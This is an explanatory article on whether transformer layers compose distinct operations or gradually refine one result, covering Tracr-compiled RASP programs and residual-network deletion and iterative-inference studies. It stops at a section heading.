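# Gradual refinement or one operation per layer: how trained and compiled transformers use their depth

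## What a transformer layer does, and two accounts of how layers work together

Most large language models are transformers, which are neural networks made of a stack of layers. The layers share one design, but each has its own weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 96 layers, while small models have about a dozen. Text passes through the layers in order, so a model's depth, or number of layers, limits how many operations it can perform in sequence before it produces an output.

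The layers of a model might each carry out a separate step, like the lines of a computer program, or they might all work on one answer, each improving it slightly. Engineers can build the first kind of transformer by writing the program themselves. Language models get their weights from training, and nobody specifies what each layer should do, so researchers have to find out by experiment.

### Tokens and the next-token distribution

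A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it by assigning a probability to every candidate. Its running example is the phrase "So long and thanks for". With a vocabulary of only four words, the probabilities for the next word are 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". The next-token distribution is the set of probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. To generate text, software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

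The model computes the probabilities from raw scores called logits. Jurafsky and Martin use logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for the same phrase. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so the probabilities are positive and sum to 1. Four equal logits would give each word a probability of 0.25.

Much of the evidence about depth depends on comparing two such distributions, for instance the model's final one and one that a researcher extracts halfway up the stack. The usual measure is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. For a reference distribution P and another distribution Q it is

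`KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) · ln( P(w) / Q(w) )`

where the sum runs over every token w. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as Q puts too little probability on tokens that P favours. With the four-word distribution above as P, and 0.25 for each word as Q, it comes to about 0.17. Exchanging P and Q generally changes the result, so it is not a distance in the strict sense.

### Inside one layer

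A transformer has one vector, a list of numbers, for each token position. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector that represents that token, and every layer adds something to it. This running vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) set out this view of the transformer, and textbooks now use it.

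A layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer is the only component that brings in information from other positions, as Jurafsky and Martin (2025) note in an earlier draft of the textbook. It computes a query vector for the current position, and a key vector and a value vector for that position and every earlier one. It then takes the dot product of the query with each key, scales the results, applies a softmax to get weights, and outputs the weighted sum of the values. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own matrices, and their outputs are added together. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function such as setting negative numbers to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

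In the notation of Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, the effect of layer l is

`h_(l+1) = h_l + a_l + m_l`

Here h_l is the residual stream on entry to the layer, a_l is the output of attention, and m_l is the output of the MLP. Attention takes h_l as input and the MLP takes h_l + a_l, so the MLP can use what attention in the same layer has just added. A single layer can therefore perform two operations, with the second depending on the first. Each sublayer begins with layer norm, which rescales its input to a standard size. Applying the equation at every layer gives a final stream equal to the embedding plus the outputs of all the sublayers. A final layer norm and the unembedding matrix turn that sum into logits.

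Researchers say that a layer "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the stream by a matrix, and "writes" when it adds its output. Elhage and colleagues point out that information stays in the stream until a layer deletes it, for example by adding its negative. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, so layers can store different information along different directions, and a layer near the top can read what a layer near the bottom wrote.

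According to Jurafsky and Martin, the stream mostly represents the current token in the early layers and usually represents the following token in the highest layers. The update equation specifies that each layer adds to the stream but not what it adds, so the stream could change from one state to the other in almost any way.

### Learning weights and compiling them

Training finds the weights by gradient descent. The software runs the model on real text and computes the cross-entropy loss at each position, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. If "all" follows "So long and thanks for", the loss is −ln 0.44, or 0.82. If "that" follows, it is 2.53. Backpropagation then computes, for every weight, which direction of change would lower the average loss, and the software moves each weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this across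 the training text, which for current models runs to trillions of tokens. The loss depends only on the final distribution, so it does not directly reward a tidy division of labour among the layers.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that takes a program and calculates transformer weights that execute it, without using training text or a loss function. The program is written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to attention heads and MLPs. The author of the program can say what each layer does because the compiler put the operation there.

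### Sequential composition and gradual refinement

In sequential composition, later layers compute new quantities from the finished results of earlier layers. Compiled models are built to work this way, and gradient descent can also produce sequential composition, at least in small models. Elhage and colleagues trained one- and two-layer models without MLPs and found induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by locating an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came after it. Induction heads use the output of a head in an earlier layer, and they developed only in models with at least two attention layers.

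In gradual refinement, many layers each make a small correction to the same quantity. Csordás and colleagues ask whether deeper models compose features into computations that are impossible in a shallow model, or spread the same kind of computation over more layers.

Refinement has two forms. In smooth refinement, each correction continues the one before, much as a numerical solver follows a curve in small steps. In ensemble averaging, the layers add similar estimates whose errors are largely independent and partly cancel. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, also distinguish these two forms from one operation per layer. They call one operation per layer "compositional assembly" and smooth refinement "procedural assembly", and they use "ensemble averaging" as it is used here.

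A toy calculation makes the differences concrete. Suppose that a network of three layers must produce the value 8.

- **Sequential composition.** The input is 3, and the stream has three empty slots, a, b and c, of which c is the output. Layer 1 writes a = 3 − 1 = 2. Layer 2 writes b = a² = 4. Layer 3 writes c = 2b = 8.
- **Smooth refinement.** There is one slot, which starts at 0. Each layer adds half of the gap that remains between the slot's value and 8, so the corrections are 4, 2 and 1.
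- **Ensemble averaging.** There is again one slot. Each layer makes its own rough estimate of the answer and adds a third of it. The estimates are 9, 6 and 7.5, so the layers add 3, 2 and 2.5.

| Value in the output slot | Sequential composition | Smooth refinement | Ensemble averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| After layer 2 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| After layer 3 | 8 | 7 | 7.5 |
| At the end, with layer 2 deleted | 0 | 6 | 5.5 |
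| At the end, with layers 2 and 3 swapped | 0 | 7 | 7.5 |

The composed network is exact but brittle. Without layer 2, slot b stays empty and layer 3 has nothing to double. Swapping layers 2 and 3 has the same effect, because layer 3 then runs before b is filled. The other two networks never quite reach 8, but they degrade only mildly under the same changes. Deleting a layer from the averaging network removes one of three shares, and with 60 layers it would remove one of 60. Rescaling, which layer norm does in a real transformer, can make up for part of the loss. Here it would give the average of the two remaining estimates, 9 and 7.5, which is 8.25.

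### Refining a prediction and refining a feature

In a language model, "the same quantity" can mean either the prediction or an internal feature. The prediction is the next-token distribution that the stream would yield if the model stopped at a given point. An internal feature is a property of the text, such as whether the previous token was "thanks", that the stream represents along its own direction.

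Csordás and colleagues study features by measuring the cosine similarity between what a layer adds and what the stream already holds. A value near zero suggests that the layer is writing something new, a positive value that it is strengthening an existing feature, and a negative value that it is erasing one. This measure is rough because models probably pack more features into the stream than it has dimensions. The features then overlap, so when a layer writes one feature while erasing another, the similarity may not reveal the new one. They study predictions by computing the KL divergence between an intermediate distribution and the final one.

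These two measurements can give opposite impressions of the same model. Suppose a hypothetical five-layer model, ignoring layer norm, processes "So long and thanks for". At the last position, attention in layer 1 writes the value 1 along a reserved direction because the previous token was "thanks". Layers 2 to 5 each read that value and, where it is 1, add a quarter of the final logits (0.3, 0.225, 0.025 and −0.125 for the four words). If we extract a prediction after each layer and compare it with the final distribution, the KL divergences are about 0.17, 0.09, 0.04, 0.01 and 0. The model refines its prediction gradually, but the feature that the later layers depend on appears complete in a single step, in layer 1.

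Deleting layers from this model distinguishes the two. Without any one of layers 2 to 5, the final divergence is about 0.01 and "all" is still the most probable word. Without layer 1, the later layers add nothing, and all four words end up with a probability of 0.25. It is just as easy to build a model that does the reverse, in which several layers gradually sharpen a feature but the prediction does not change until a last layer converts the feature into logits. A gradual change in the prediction is therefore weak evidence about how the features behind it arose.

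### What each account predicts

The accounts lead to different expectations for four kinds of experiment.

| Experiment | Sequential composition | Smooth refinement | Ensemble averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read out a prediction early | Poor until the step that yields the answer, then a jump; simple inputs finish in fewer layers | Steady improvement, with each change continuing the last | Improvement on average, with noise; no layer is decisive |
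| Delete one layer | Every later step that needs its result fails | A small shortfall, which later layers partly make up | The loss of one estimate among many |
| Swap two layers | Failure if one needs the other's result | Little harm for neighbours, more for layers far apart | Little harm at any distance |
| Train a deeper model | Early layers match those of the shallow model; the extra layers compute something new | The same path in finer steps, so each layer changes the stream less | More estimates, each with a smaller share, and errors that cancel better |

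Liu and colleagues derive the expectations about depth and the prediction that simple inputs should finish early under composition. The expectations about deleting and swapping layers are looser and mostly follow from the toy calculation. For example, smooth refinement tolerates any swap if all layers apply the same rule, as in the halving example, but not if each layer has adapted to its own part of the path.

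The entry on averaging and depth is based on how errors add up. If ℓ layers each contribute an estimate with weight 1/ℓ, each also contributes an error of order 1/ℓ. Independent errors partly cancel, and their sum is typically of order 1/√ℓ, so using four times as many layers halves the error. If the errors all point in the same direction, they do not cancel, and adding layers does not reduce the total error.

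Composition is also harder to rule out than the table suggests. A layer that performs a step in arithmetic will seem dispensable on text without numbers, and two composed steps can be swapped without harm if neither depends on the other. A model also need not follow one account throughout. Liu and colleagues allow for groups of layers that do different jobs, with averaging inside each group. Deleting one layer from a group of ten would then do little damage, but deleting all ten would remove a step that later groups rely on.

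## How a compiler assigns program steps to layers

A compiler that turns a program into a transformer must decide which sublayer carries out each operation. An operation has to run after the operations whose results it uses, but this often leaves more than one correct layout, and Tracr picks one by a simple rule. Tracr's compiled models are small enough that a person can work out by hand what happens when a step is missing or runs at the wrong time, so they give a reference point for experiments that make the same changes to trained models.

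### The RASP language

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language, to describe what a transformer can compute. A RASP program works on sequences with one value per token position. The sequences `tokens`, which is the input, and `indices`, which numbers the positions from 0, are built in, and the program computes all others from them.

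An elementwise operation produces a new value at each position from values already at that position. On the input "hello", `indices + 1` gives 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. In a transformer, MLPs perform these operations, since they also process each position separately.

Moving information between positions takes two operations. `select` compares a sequence of keys with a sequence of queries and returns a yes-or-no table with a row for each query position and a column for each key position. For each row, `aggregate` averages the values of a third sequence at the selected positions. If a row selects the first two entries of 10, 20, 30, the result for that row is 15. A `select` and its `aggregate` together correspond to one attention head. Weiss and colleagues also provide `selector_width`, which counts the selected entries in each row. On "hello", a selector that matches identical letters has widths 1,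 1, 2, 2, 1.

RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer cannot repeat its layers as many times as an input requires. Therefore, every program is a fixed set of steps, which a compiler can lay out in advance.

The main example in the Tracr paper is `frac_prevs`, which computes at each position the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", counting the current one:

```
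is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input "xacx", `is_x` is 1, 0, 0, 1. For each position, the selector `prevs` picks out that position and all earlier ones, so `aggregate` averages the first one, two, three and four values of `is_x`. The output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

### From program to weights

The RASP tool that Weiss and colleagues released infers how many layers and heads a program needs, but it does not produce weights. Tracr produces weights in six steps.

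1. It traces the program into a graph. Each operation is a node, and an arrow runs from each node to every node that uses its result. The inputs `tokens` and `indices` have no incoming arrows.
2. It works out which values each variable can take. The vocabulary and the maximum input length are finite, so the list of values is finite too. A categorical variable gets one dimension of the residual stream per possible value, with a 1 in the dimension for the current value and 0 in the rest. A numerical variable gets a single dimension that holds the number.
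3. It translates each operation, independently of the others, into an MLP or an attention head. An MLP for a categorical variable is a lookup table, and an MLP for a numerical one is a piecewise linear approximation. For attention, Tracr multiplies the scores by 100 by default, so the softmax gives the selected positions almost exactly equal weights and the others almost none. Softmax weights have to sum to 1, so a row that selects nothing attends to a special beginning-of-sequence token, which every input must start with.
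4. It assigns these components to sublayers.
5. It builds the residual stream by setting the dimensions of all the variables side by side. Each variable keeps its own dimensions from the first layer to the last, even if the program needs it only briefly.
6. It joins components that share a sublayer, so that parallel MLPs become one wider MLP and parallel heads become one attention sublayer, and then writes out the weight matrices.

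### The assignment rule

Ideally, step 4 would find the smallest transformer that runs the program. Lindner and colleagues describe this as a combinatorial optimisation problem and use a heuristic instead. Tracr's code implements the heuristic as follows.

1. For each operation, count the operations on the longest path that leads to it from an input, including the operation itself. Call this number its depth. A `select` does not add to the count, because it shares a head with its `aggregate`.
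2. Give each depth its own layer. Operations at the same depth cannot depend on one another, so they can run in parallel.
3. Go through the depths in order. Wherever one depth contains only attention and the next contains only MLPs, merge the two into a single layer.
4. Within each layer, put the heads in the attention sublayer and the elementwise operations in the MLP sublayer.

The compiler has to use the longest path because an operation can run only after all its inputs are available. In `frac_prevs`, the `aggregate` uses `indices`, which is available from the start, and `is_x`, which an MLP has to compute first. The shortest path would give the `aggregate` a depth of 1 and place it in the first attention sublayer, before any MLP had computed `is_x`.

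Lindner and colleagues call the path length an upper bound on the layer number. This is correct for the layer that Tracr chooses. Each depth starts with its own layer, and merging can only lower the number, so an operation at depth d never ends up later than layer d. The operation could still run later than that if no other step uses its result in the meantime. The path length is also a lower bound on the sublayer in which an operation can run. An operation at depth d comes at the end of a chain of d operations, no two of which can share a sublayer, so it cannot run before the d-th sublayer.

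For `frac_prevs`, the rule gives `is_x` a depth of 1 and puts it in the first MLP sublayer, MLP 1. The `aggregate` has a depth of 2 and goes in the second attention sublayer, Attn 2. Merging does not apply because the MLP comes before the attention. Tracr fills the unused sublayers, Attn 1 and MLP 2, with no-ops, which add zero to the stream. The model has two attention–MLP pairs, but Lindner and colleagues describe it as having four layers because they count sublayers.

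The authors acknowledge that their method returns a correct but sometimes suboptimal allocation, and the merging rule explains why. Take a program with four steps:

- A, an attention step, copies the previous token.
- B, an MLP step, checks whether that copy is "x".
- C, an MLP step, checks whether the current token is "x".
- D, an attention step, compares the results of B and C across positions.

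A and C have depth 1, B has depth 2 and D has depth 3. Depth 1 contains both attention and an MLP, so Tracr cannot merge it with depth 2. It puts A in Attn 1, C in MLP 1, B in MLP 2 and D in Attn 3, using three layers. Two layers would be enough, because B and C can share MLP 1 and D can then run in Attn 2. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a constraint solver could replace Tracr's heuristic.

Sun and Toneva (2026) likewise note in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that Tracr models often have more layers than they need. In a figure caption, they also call the compiled architecture minimal because it contains only the components the program requires. The two statements are compatible if "minimal" refers only to the components, since a compiler can spread a minimal set of components over more layers than necessary.

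Weiss and colleagues instead place each aggregation in a later layer than all its inputs, and each elementwise operation in the earliest layer that contains everything it depends on. Under this rule, the program with steps A to D needs two layers, and operations on the raw input add none. Their program for checking two kinds of brackets also needs two layers. It starts with the same `frac_prevs` computation and feeds the result into further attention steps, so the equivalent of `is_x` must be available before layer 1. The embedding weights could supply it, because `is_x` depends only on the token itself. Tracr instead puts this step in MLP 1.

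### Deleting and reordering steps

The two variables of `frac_prevs` change as follows while the model processes "xacx". The beginning-of-sequence position is left out.

| After | `is_x` | `frac_prevs` (the output) |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Attn 1 (no-op) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| MLP 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Attn 2 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
| MLP 2 (no-op) | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |

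The output variable contains only zeros until Attn 2 and the finished answer from then on, so it never holds an approximate answer. MLP 1 performs half of the program's computation without changing this variable.

The residual stream can contain the information in an intermediate variable before the model computes that variable, so finding the information at some depth does not establish that the model has already performed the step. In this program, the embedding fills a dimension that marks whether the token is "x" before any layer runs. Lindner and colleagues point out that this dimension carries essentially the same information as `is_x`. A classifier trained to detect "x" would therefore succeed at the embedding, even though `is_x` itself is empty until MLP 1.

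The definitions of the operations also determine what happens if someone alters the finished model.

| Change | `is_x` at the end | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
| Delete Attn 1 or MLP 2 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
| Delete MLP 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Delete Attn 2 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Run MLP 1 after Attn 2 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Run MLP 1 twice before Attn 2 | 2, 0, 0, 2 | 2, 1, 2/3, 1 |

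Without MLP 1, Attn 2 still averages over the right positions, but the values there are all zero. When MLP 1 runs too late, the final stream contains a perfect copy of `is_x`, but no later step reads it. Swapping the two entire layers has the same effect, because Attn 2 then runs before MLP 1. Running MLP 1 twice doubles the answer, because a layer adds its output to the stream instead of overwriting it.

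Three of these changes produce the same wrong output, so the output alone cannot identify which step failed. The effect of a change also depends on the input. On "acca", the correct output is zero everywhere, and the model produces it with or without MLP 1. Testing only on strings without an "x" would make every sublayer appear to do nothing.

Deleting sublayers can also have a different effect from deleting whole layers. Half of the sublayers are no-ops, and removing them doesn't change the output for any input. But each of the two layers contains one working step, so deleting either layer destroys the result.

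Weiss and colleagues conclude that any fixed order of sublayers restricts which operations a program can chain together. For example, if all the MLPs came before all the attention sublayers, no elementwise operation could use the result of an aggregation.

### A longer chain: sorting

`sort_unique` sorts a list of numbers that contains no duplicates. For each number, a first selector marks the smaller ones and `selector_width` counts them. That count is the number's target position in the sorted list. A second selector then finds, for each position in the output, the number whose target it is, and `aggregate` copies that number there. (The published listing uses `<=` for the first comparison, but positions that start at 0 require `<`, which also matches the authors' description.)

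Tracr implements `selector_width` with an attention head followed by an MLP. The head attends equally to the w selected tokens and the beginning-of-sequence token. It copies a 1 from the beginning-of-sequence token and a 0 from the others, so its output is x = 1/(1 + w). The MLP then computes the count as w = 1/x − 1.

| Sublayer | What it writes at the three positions |
|---|---|
| Attn 1 | 1/3, 1, 1/2 |
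| MLP 1 | target positions 2, 0, 1 |
| Attn 2 | sorted tokens 1, 2, 3 |
| MLP 2 | nothing |

This chain has three dependent operations, one more than `frac_prevs`, but it also fits into two layers because its first two operations are attention followed by an MLP, the same order as within a layer. If we delete Attn 1, MLP 1 receives the same value at every position and assigns all three tokens the same target. If we delete MLP 1, no token has a target, so Attn 2 selects nothing and defaults to the beginning-of-sequence token. The same happens if we swap the two layers, because Attn 2 then runs before the targets are computed. The output is not nearly sorted in any of these cases.

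A small change to a program can move every step after it to a later layer. The RASP sorting program by Weiss and colleagues handles duplicates by joining selectors with "and" and "or", which Tracr does not support. Lindner and colleagues instead add a small multiple of the position to each number to make equal numbers different, and then apply `sort_unique`. The addition is elementwise, so it occupies MLP 1. By Tracr's rule, the count then moves to Attn 2 and MLP 2, and the final reordering moves to Attn 3.

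### Why compiled steps are so separate

These clean failures depend on three features of Tracr's models, apart from the order of the steps.

Tracr gives each variable its own set of dimensions, so the variables occupy orthogonal subspaces. `frac_prevs` uses 14 dimensions, 12 for the input embeddings and one for each of its two computed variables. Writing `is_x` cannot change the stored tokens or positions, and a head that reads `is_x` picks up nothing else. Trained models probably lack this separation. Lindner and colleagues also trained compressed versions of their compiled models, in which the variables are only partly separated.

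Tracr's models also have no layer norm, so a deletion affects only the steps that use the missing variable, directly or through other steps. If the model divided each vector by its length, a deletion would also rescale the remaining variables. At the first "x" of "xacx", the stream after MLP 1 has four entries equal to 1, for the token, the position, a built-in constant and `is_x`. The rest are zero, so the vector's length is 2. Deleting MLP 1 removes `is_x` and reduces the length to √3, or about 1.73. Dividing by length would then make the three remaining entries about 15% larger and change the input to every later operation that reads them.

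Finally, the compiler computes each expression in the program only once. The expression is one node in the graph, and every operation that needs its value reads the same dimensions. If a step is missing, no later layer supplies its value. Gradient descent does not rule out duplicates, so a trained model could perform the same sequence of steps and still work after losing one layer, because a second component computes the same thing.

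### How much freedom the compiler has

In a model with two layers, `frac_prevs` has only one correct layout, because MLP 1 is the only MLP before an attention sublayer. With three layers, there are three layouts. The test for "x" can go in MLP 1, with the average in Attn 2 or Attn 3, or in MLP 2, with the average in Attn 3. With L layers there are L(L − 1)/2 layouts, or 66 for a model with 12 layers. All of them give the same output on every input, but the answer appears as early as layer 2 in some and as late as layer 12 in others. `sort_unique` has 286 layouts in a 12-layer model if the two halves of `selector_width` can be in different layers.

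A step can go in any sublayer of the right kind after its inputs are computed and before its result is first used. Spare layers and parallel branches both increase the number of possible placements. In the program with steps A to D, Tracr puts C in MLP 1, but MLP 2 would work equally well because nothing uses C's result before Attn 3. With three layers, that program has seven correct layouts, and the compiler's rule determines which one is used.

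Spare depth also changes the results of deletion experiments. Suppose a 12-layer version of `frac_prevs` computes `is_x` in layer 3 and the average in layer 9. Deleting any one of the other ten layers has no effect, and neither does swapping layers 3 and 5, because `is_x` is still computed before layer 9. A researcher who deleted single layers at random would find most of them dispensable, even though the model works entirely by sequential composition. The difference from refinement would show at layers 3 and 9, because deleting either one reduces the output to zero.

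We could know every output of a model and still not know which program it runs. Sun and Toneva wrote six RASP programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates. The claim "layer 2 sorts the list" could be true of a model running one of these programs and meaningless for a model running another, even if both always give the same answer.

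The architecture also doesn't confine a step to one layer. In a three-layer version of `frac_prevs`, MLP 1 and MLP 2 could each write 0.5 into `is_x` wherever the token is "x", and Attn 3 would read a value of 1. Deleting one of the two MLPs would halve the output, to 1/2, 1/4, 1/6, 1/4, whereas deleting the original model's only MLP reduces it to zero. Tracr never produces such a model because it translates each elementwise operation into one MLP, a restriction that gradient descent doesn't have.

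## Theory: why residual networks might refine instead of compose

The idea that many layers refine one result comes from research on residual networks, a family of image classifiers that He and colleagues introduced in 2015. A residual network consists of blocks of a few layers each. A skip connection carries each block's input past the block and adds it to the block's output:

`h_(i+1) = h_i + F_i(h_i)`

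Here h_i is the state before block i, and F_i is the function the block computes. A transformer's residual stream follows the same rule, with an attention or MLP sublayer as the block. In earlier image networks, each layer's output replaced its input, and researchers generally assumed that each layer represented the image at a new level of abstraction, from edges through simple shapes to whole objects. From 2016, several groups argued that most blocks of a residual network do not produce a new level of abstraction.

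### Many paths through one network

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, trained a residual network with 54 blocks (110 layers) on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten categories. They deleted one block at a time, leaving only its skip connection. Most deletions had no noticeable effect, though blocks that reduce the image's resolution mattered somewhat more. In a 15-layer VGG network, which has no skip connections, deleting any single layer reduced accuracy to chance.

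To explain the difference, they expanded the update rule. For two blocks it gives

`h_2 = h_0 + F_1(h_0) + F_2(h_0 + F_1(h_0))`

Information can go through each block or around it, so two blocks give four paths and n blocks give 2^n. The number of paths through exactly k blocks is the binomial coefficient n!/(k!(n − k)!), the same as the number of ways to get k heads in n coin tosses. Path lengths therefore cluster around n/2. With 54 blocks, more than 95% of the paths go through 19 to 35 of them. Deleting a block leaves half of the paths intact, whereas VGG has only one path, so deleting any layer breaks it.

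If the paths behave like the members of an ensemble, error should rise smoothly as they are removed. Deleting ten random blocks raised the error rate from about 6% to around 20%, and deleting 20 severely reduced performance. Swapping random pairs of blocks also raised the error gradually.

Deleting ten blocks leaves only one path in 1,024, so the paths can't all matter equally. Veit and colleagues measured the gradient reaching the input along single paths and found that it shrinks roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on the path. Almost all of the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of the total. They then trained a new network using a random 23 of the 54 blocks for each batch of images, so that most paths were short. Its error was 5.96%, not significantly different from the 6.10% for normal training.

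*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) tests networks that run several functions in parallel in each block and add up their outputs. A 14-layer network with ten functions per block had an error of 6.42% on CIFAR-10, compared with 6.61% and 6.37% for two versions of the 110-layer residual network with about the same number of weights. Functions in the same block cannot use each other's results, so this task evidently needs far fewer than 110 successive steps. The comparison does not show how the 110-layer networks compute their answers.

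NIPS accepted the paper by Veit and colleagues, but several reviewers questioned its interpretation in the published reviews (NIPS, 2016). One pointed out that splitting the computation into 2^n separate terms is exact only if the blocks are linear. Suppose h_0 is 1 and F_1 adds 2, so that F_2 receives 3. If F_2 triples its input, it outputs 9, which is also the sum of the 3 and 6 it would output for 1 and 2 separately. If F_2 squares its input, it still outputs 9, but its separate outputs for 1 and 2 would be 1 and 4, which add up to 5. The two paths into F_2 then have no separate contributions that we could add or remove.

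Another reviewer offered a simpler explanation, that deleting one block changes little because its output is small compared with the sum of all the blocks' outputs. The reviewer also noted that the members of an ensemble could all make the same prediction, and that the experiments don't rule this out.

Counting paths also cannot show whether a network refines or composes. Tracr's `frac_prevs` model has four sublayers and therefore 16 paths. Deleting MLP 1 leaves eight of them, but the output drops to zero because the answer depends on the path through MLP 1 and then Attn 2.

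### Re-estimating the same features

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) argued in *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* that a block can still work when an earlier one is missing because successive blocks estimate the same features. Residual image networks divide their blocks into stages, and a projection between stages changes the dimensions of the state. On this account, the first block of a stage makes a rough estimate of a set of features and the remaining blocks refine it. The network composes between stages, where the projection starts a new level of abstraction. If a block is missing, the next one receives a noisier version of the features it normally works on.

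Greff and colleagues express this as a condition on averages. Let a_k be the value of a feature after block k of a stage, and A the value towards which the stage is converging. The estimate can be wrong for any one image, but it should be right on average over all images:

`E[a_k − A] = 0`

Subtracting this condition for block k − 1 from the condition for block k shows that block k's update must average to zero. One of the NIPS reviewers had noticed evidence of this in the deletion experiments. If a block added the same constant to every image's state, later blocks could learn to expect it, and deleting the block would then do damage. Deleting blocks had only mild effects, which suggests that no block adds a large constant.

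Greff and colleagues tested the condition on a 50-layer residual network, using 5,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mean error was close to zero in the first three of the four stages, and its standard deviation fell from block to block. In the last stage, which has three blocks, the estimates were too low on average.

This is a fairly weak test, because a composed step can also pass it. For example, a feature could be 0 for every image until one block sets it to +1 for half of the images and −1 for the other half. The mean error is zero before and after that block, and its standard deviation falls from 1 to 0, even though the block computes something new in one step. If the stage's own output is used in place of A, the error must also reach zero by the last block, whatever the blocks do.

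Pictures of individual features are more direct evidence. Greff and colleagues reproduce a visualisation by Chu, Yang and Tadinada of the nine image patches that most strongly activate one filter. After the first block of a stage, three of the patches showed light sources and six showed shiny reflections. In later blocks, eight of the nine showed reflections, so the filter kept roughly the same meaning but became more selective.

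Greff and colleagues also found a task on which simple addition worked badly. They tested different kinds of layer in a small language model that builds words from characters, and measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss. Ordinary layers gave 92.6 and residual layers 91.3. Layers with a learned gate that can shrink the old value before adding a new one gave about 79. They argue that this task requires the model to replace some features, depending on others, while keeping the rest.

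A transformer's residual stream has the same width from the first layer to the last, with no projections between stages. So even if each group of layers works on one level of representation, the architecture does not mark where a group ends.

### Blocks as steps down the loss gradient

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave a mathematical reason why training might produce refinement. Let L(h) be the loss if the network's final classifier were applied directly to the state h. For a small update F(h), a first-order Taylor expansion gives

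`L(h + F(h)) ≈ L(h) + F(h)·∇L(h)`

The gradient ∇L(h) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The dot product is negative if the update points at least partly the other way, and the loss then falls. Applying the expansion to one block after another gives

`L(h_final) ≈ L(h_i) + Σ F_j(h_j)·∇L(h_j)`

where the sum runs over block i and all later blocks. Training lowers the left-hand side, and one way to do so is to make every term in the sum negative. Each block then behaves like a step of gradient descent, except that it changes the state for one image, while ordinary training changes the weights.

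The approximation is accurate only for small updates. For example, if the state is a single number, h = 4, and the loss is (8 − h)², then the loss is 16 and its gradient is −8. For an update of 0.2, the formula predicts a loss of 14.4, close to the true value of 14.44. An update of 4 reaches the target exactly, so the true loss is 0, but the formula predicts −16.

The sum also leaves out how one block helps another. In the composed toy network that turns 3 into 8, only layer 3 writes to the output slot c. With the loss (8 − c)², layers 1 and 2 do not affect the loss directly, so their terms are zero. Layer 3 gets all the credit, although it could not produce its update without the other two. Training can therefore also lower the final loss by having an early block write something that makes a later block's update more useful. The derivation does not rule this out or show that it is rare.

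Jastrzębski and colleagues measured what trained blocks do in four residual networks. On CIFAR-10, the cosine between a block's update and the loss gradient was negative for every block, and more negative for later blocks. For the last block of a 110-layer network it was around −0.1. The state there has 4,096 dimensions, and two random directions in such a space typically have a cosine of about ±0.016, so the alignment is real. But at a cosine of −0.1, 99% of the update's squared length is orthogonal to the gradient and has no first-order effect on the loss.

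In the two networks without projections between blocks, the first block's update was up to twice as long as its input, and later updates were much smaller. Deleting the first few blocks, especially the first, was catastrophic, while deleting most later blocks had minimal effect. In the two networks with projections, the contrast was weaker, and no single deletion had a drastic effect. Jastrzębski and colleagues conclude that a network needs some layers that change the representation substantially, and that the early blocks do this if no projections do. The first-order argument is least reliable for these early blocks because their updates are large.

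If the later blocks all apply the same correction, running one of them more often should keep improving the answer. Repeating the last block of the 110-layer network 20 more times made the activations explode, so the researchers scaled down the block's output. Accuracy on 51 borderline test images then rose from 43% to 53%, or about five images, but the loss on the whole test set increased.

The later blocks should also be able to share one set of weights. Jastrzębski and colleagues trained a 110-layer network in which the blocks of each stage shared weights from the fifth block on. It did worse on new images than an ordinary 38-layer network with about as many weights. Performance recovered when each repetition had its own batch normalisation, a step that rescales features using their average and spread over a batch of images. The table gives test errors on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar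 dataset with 100 categories.

| Network | Weights | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-100 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 layers, no sharing | about 0.57 million | 6.99% | 29.66% |
| 110 layers, shared, separate normalisation | about 0.57 million | 6.62% | 29.94% |
| 110 layers, no sharing | about 1.7 million | 6.13% | 27.54% |

With the fix, repeating blocks helped slightly on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100, and giving each block its own weights worked better on both. The later blocks don't all perform the same operation, but they are similar enough to share most of their weights with a moderate loss in performance.

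### Layers as steps along a curve

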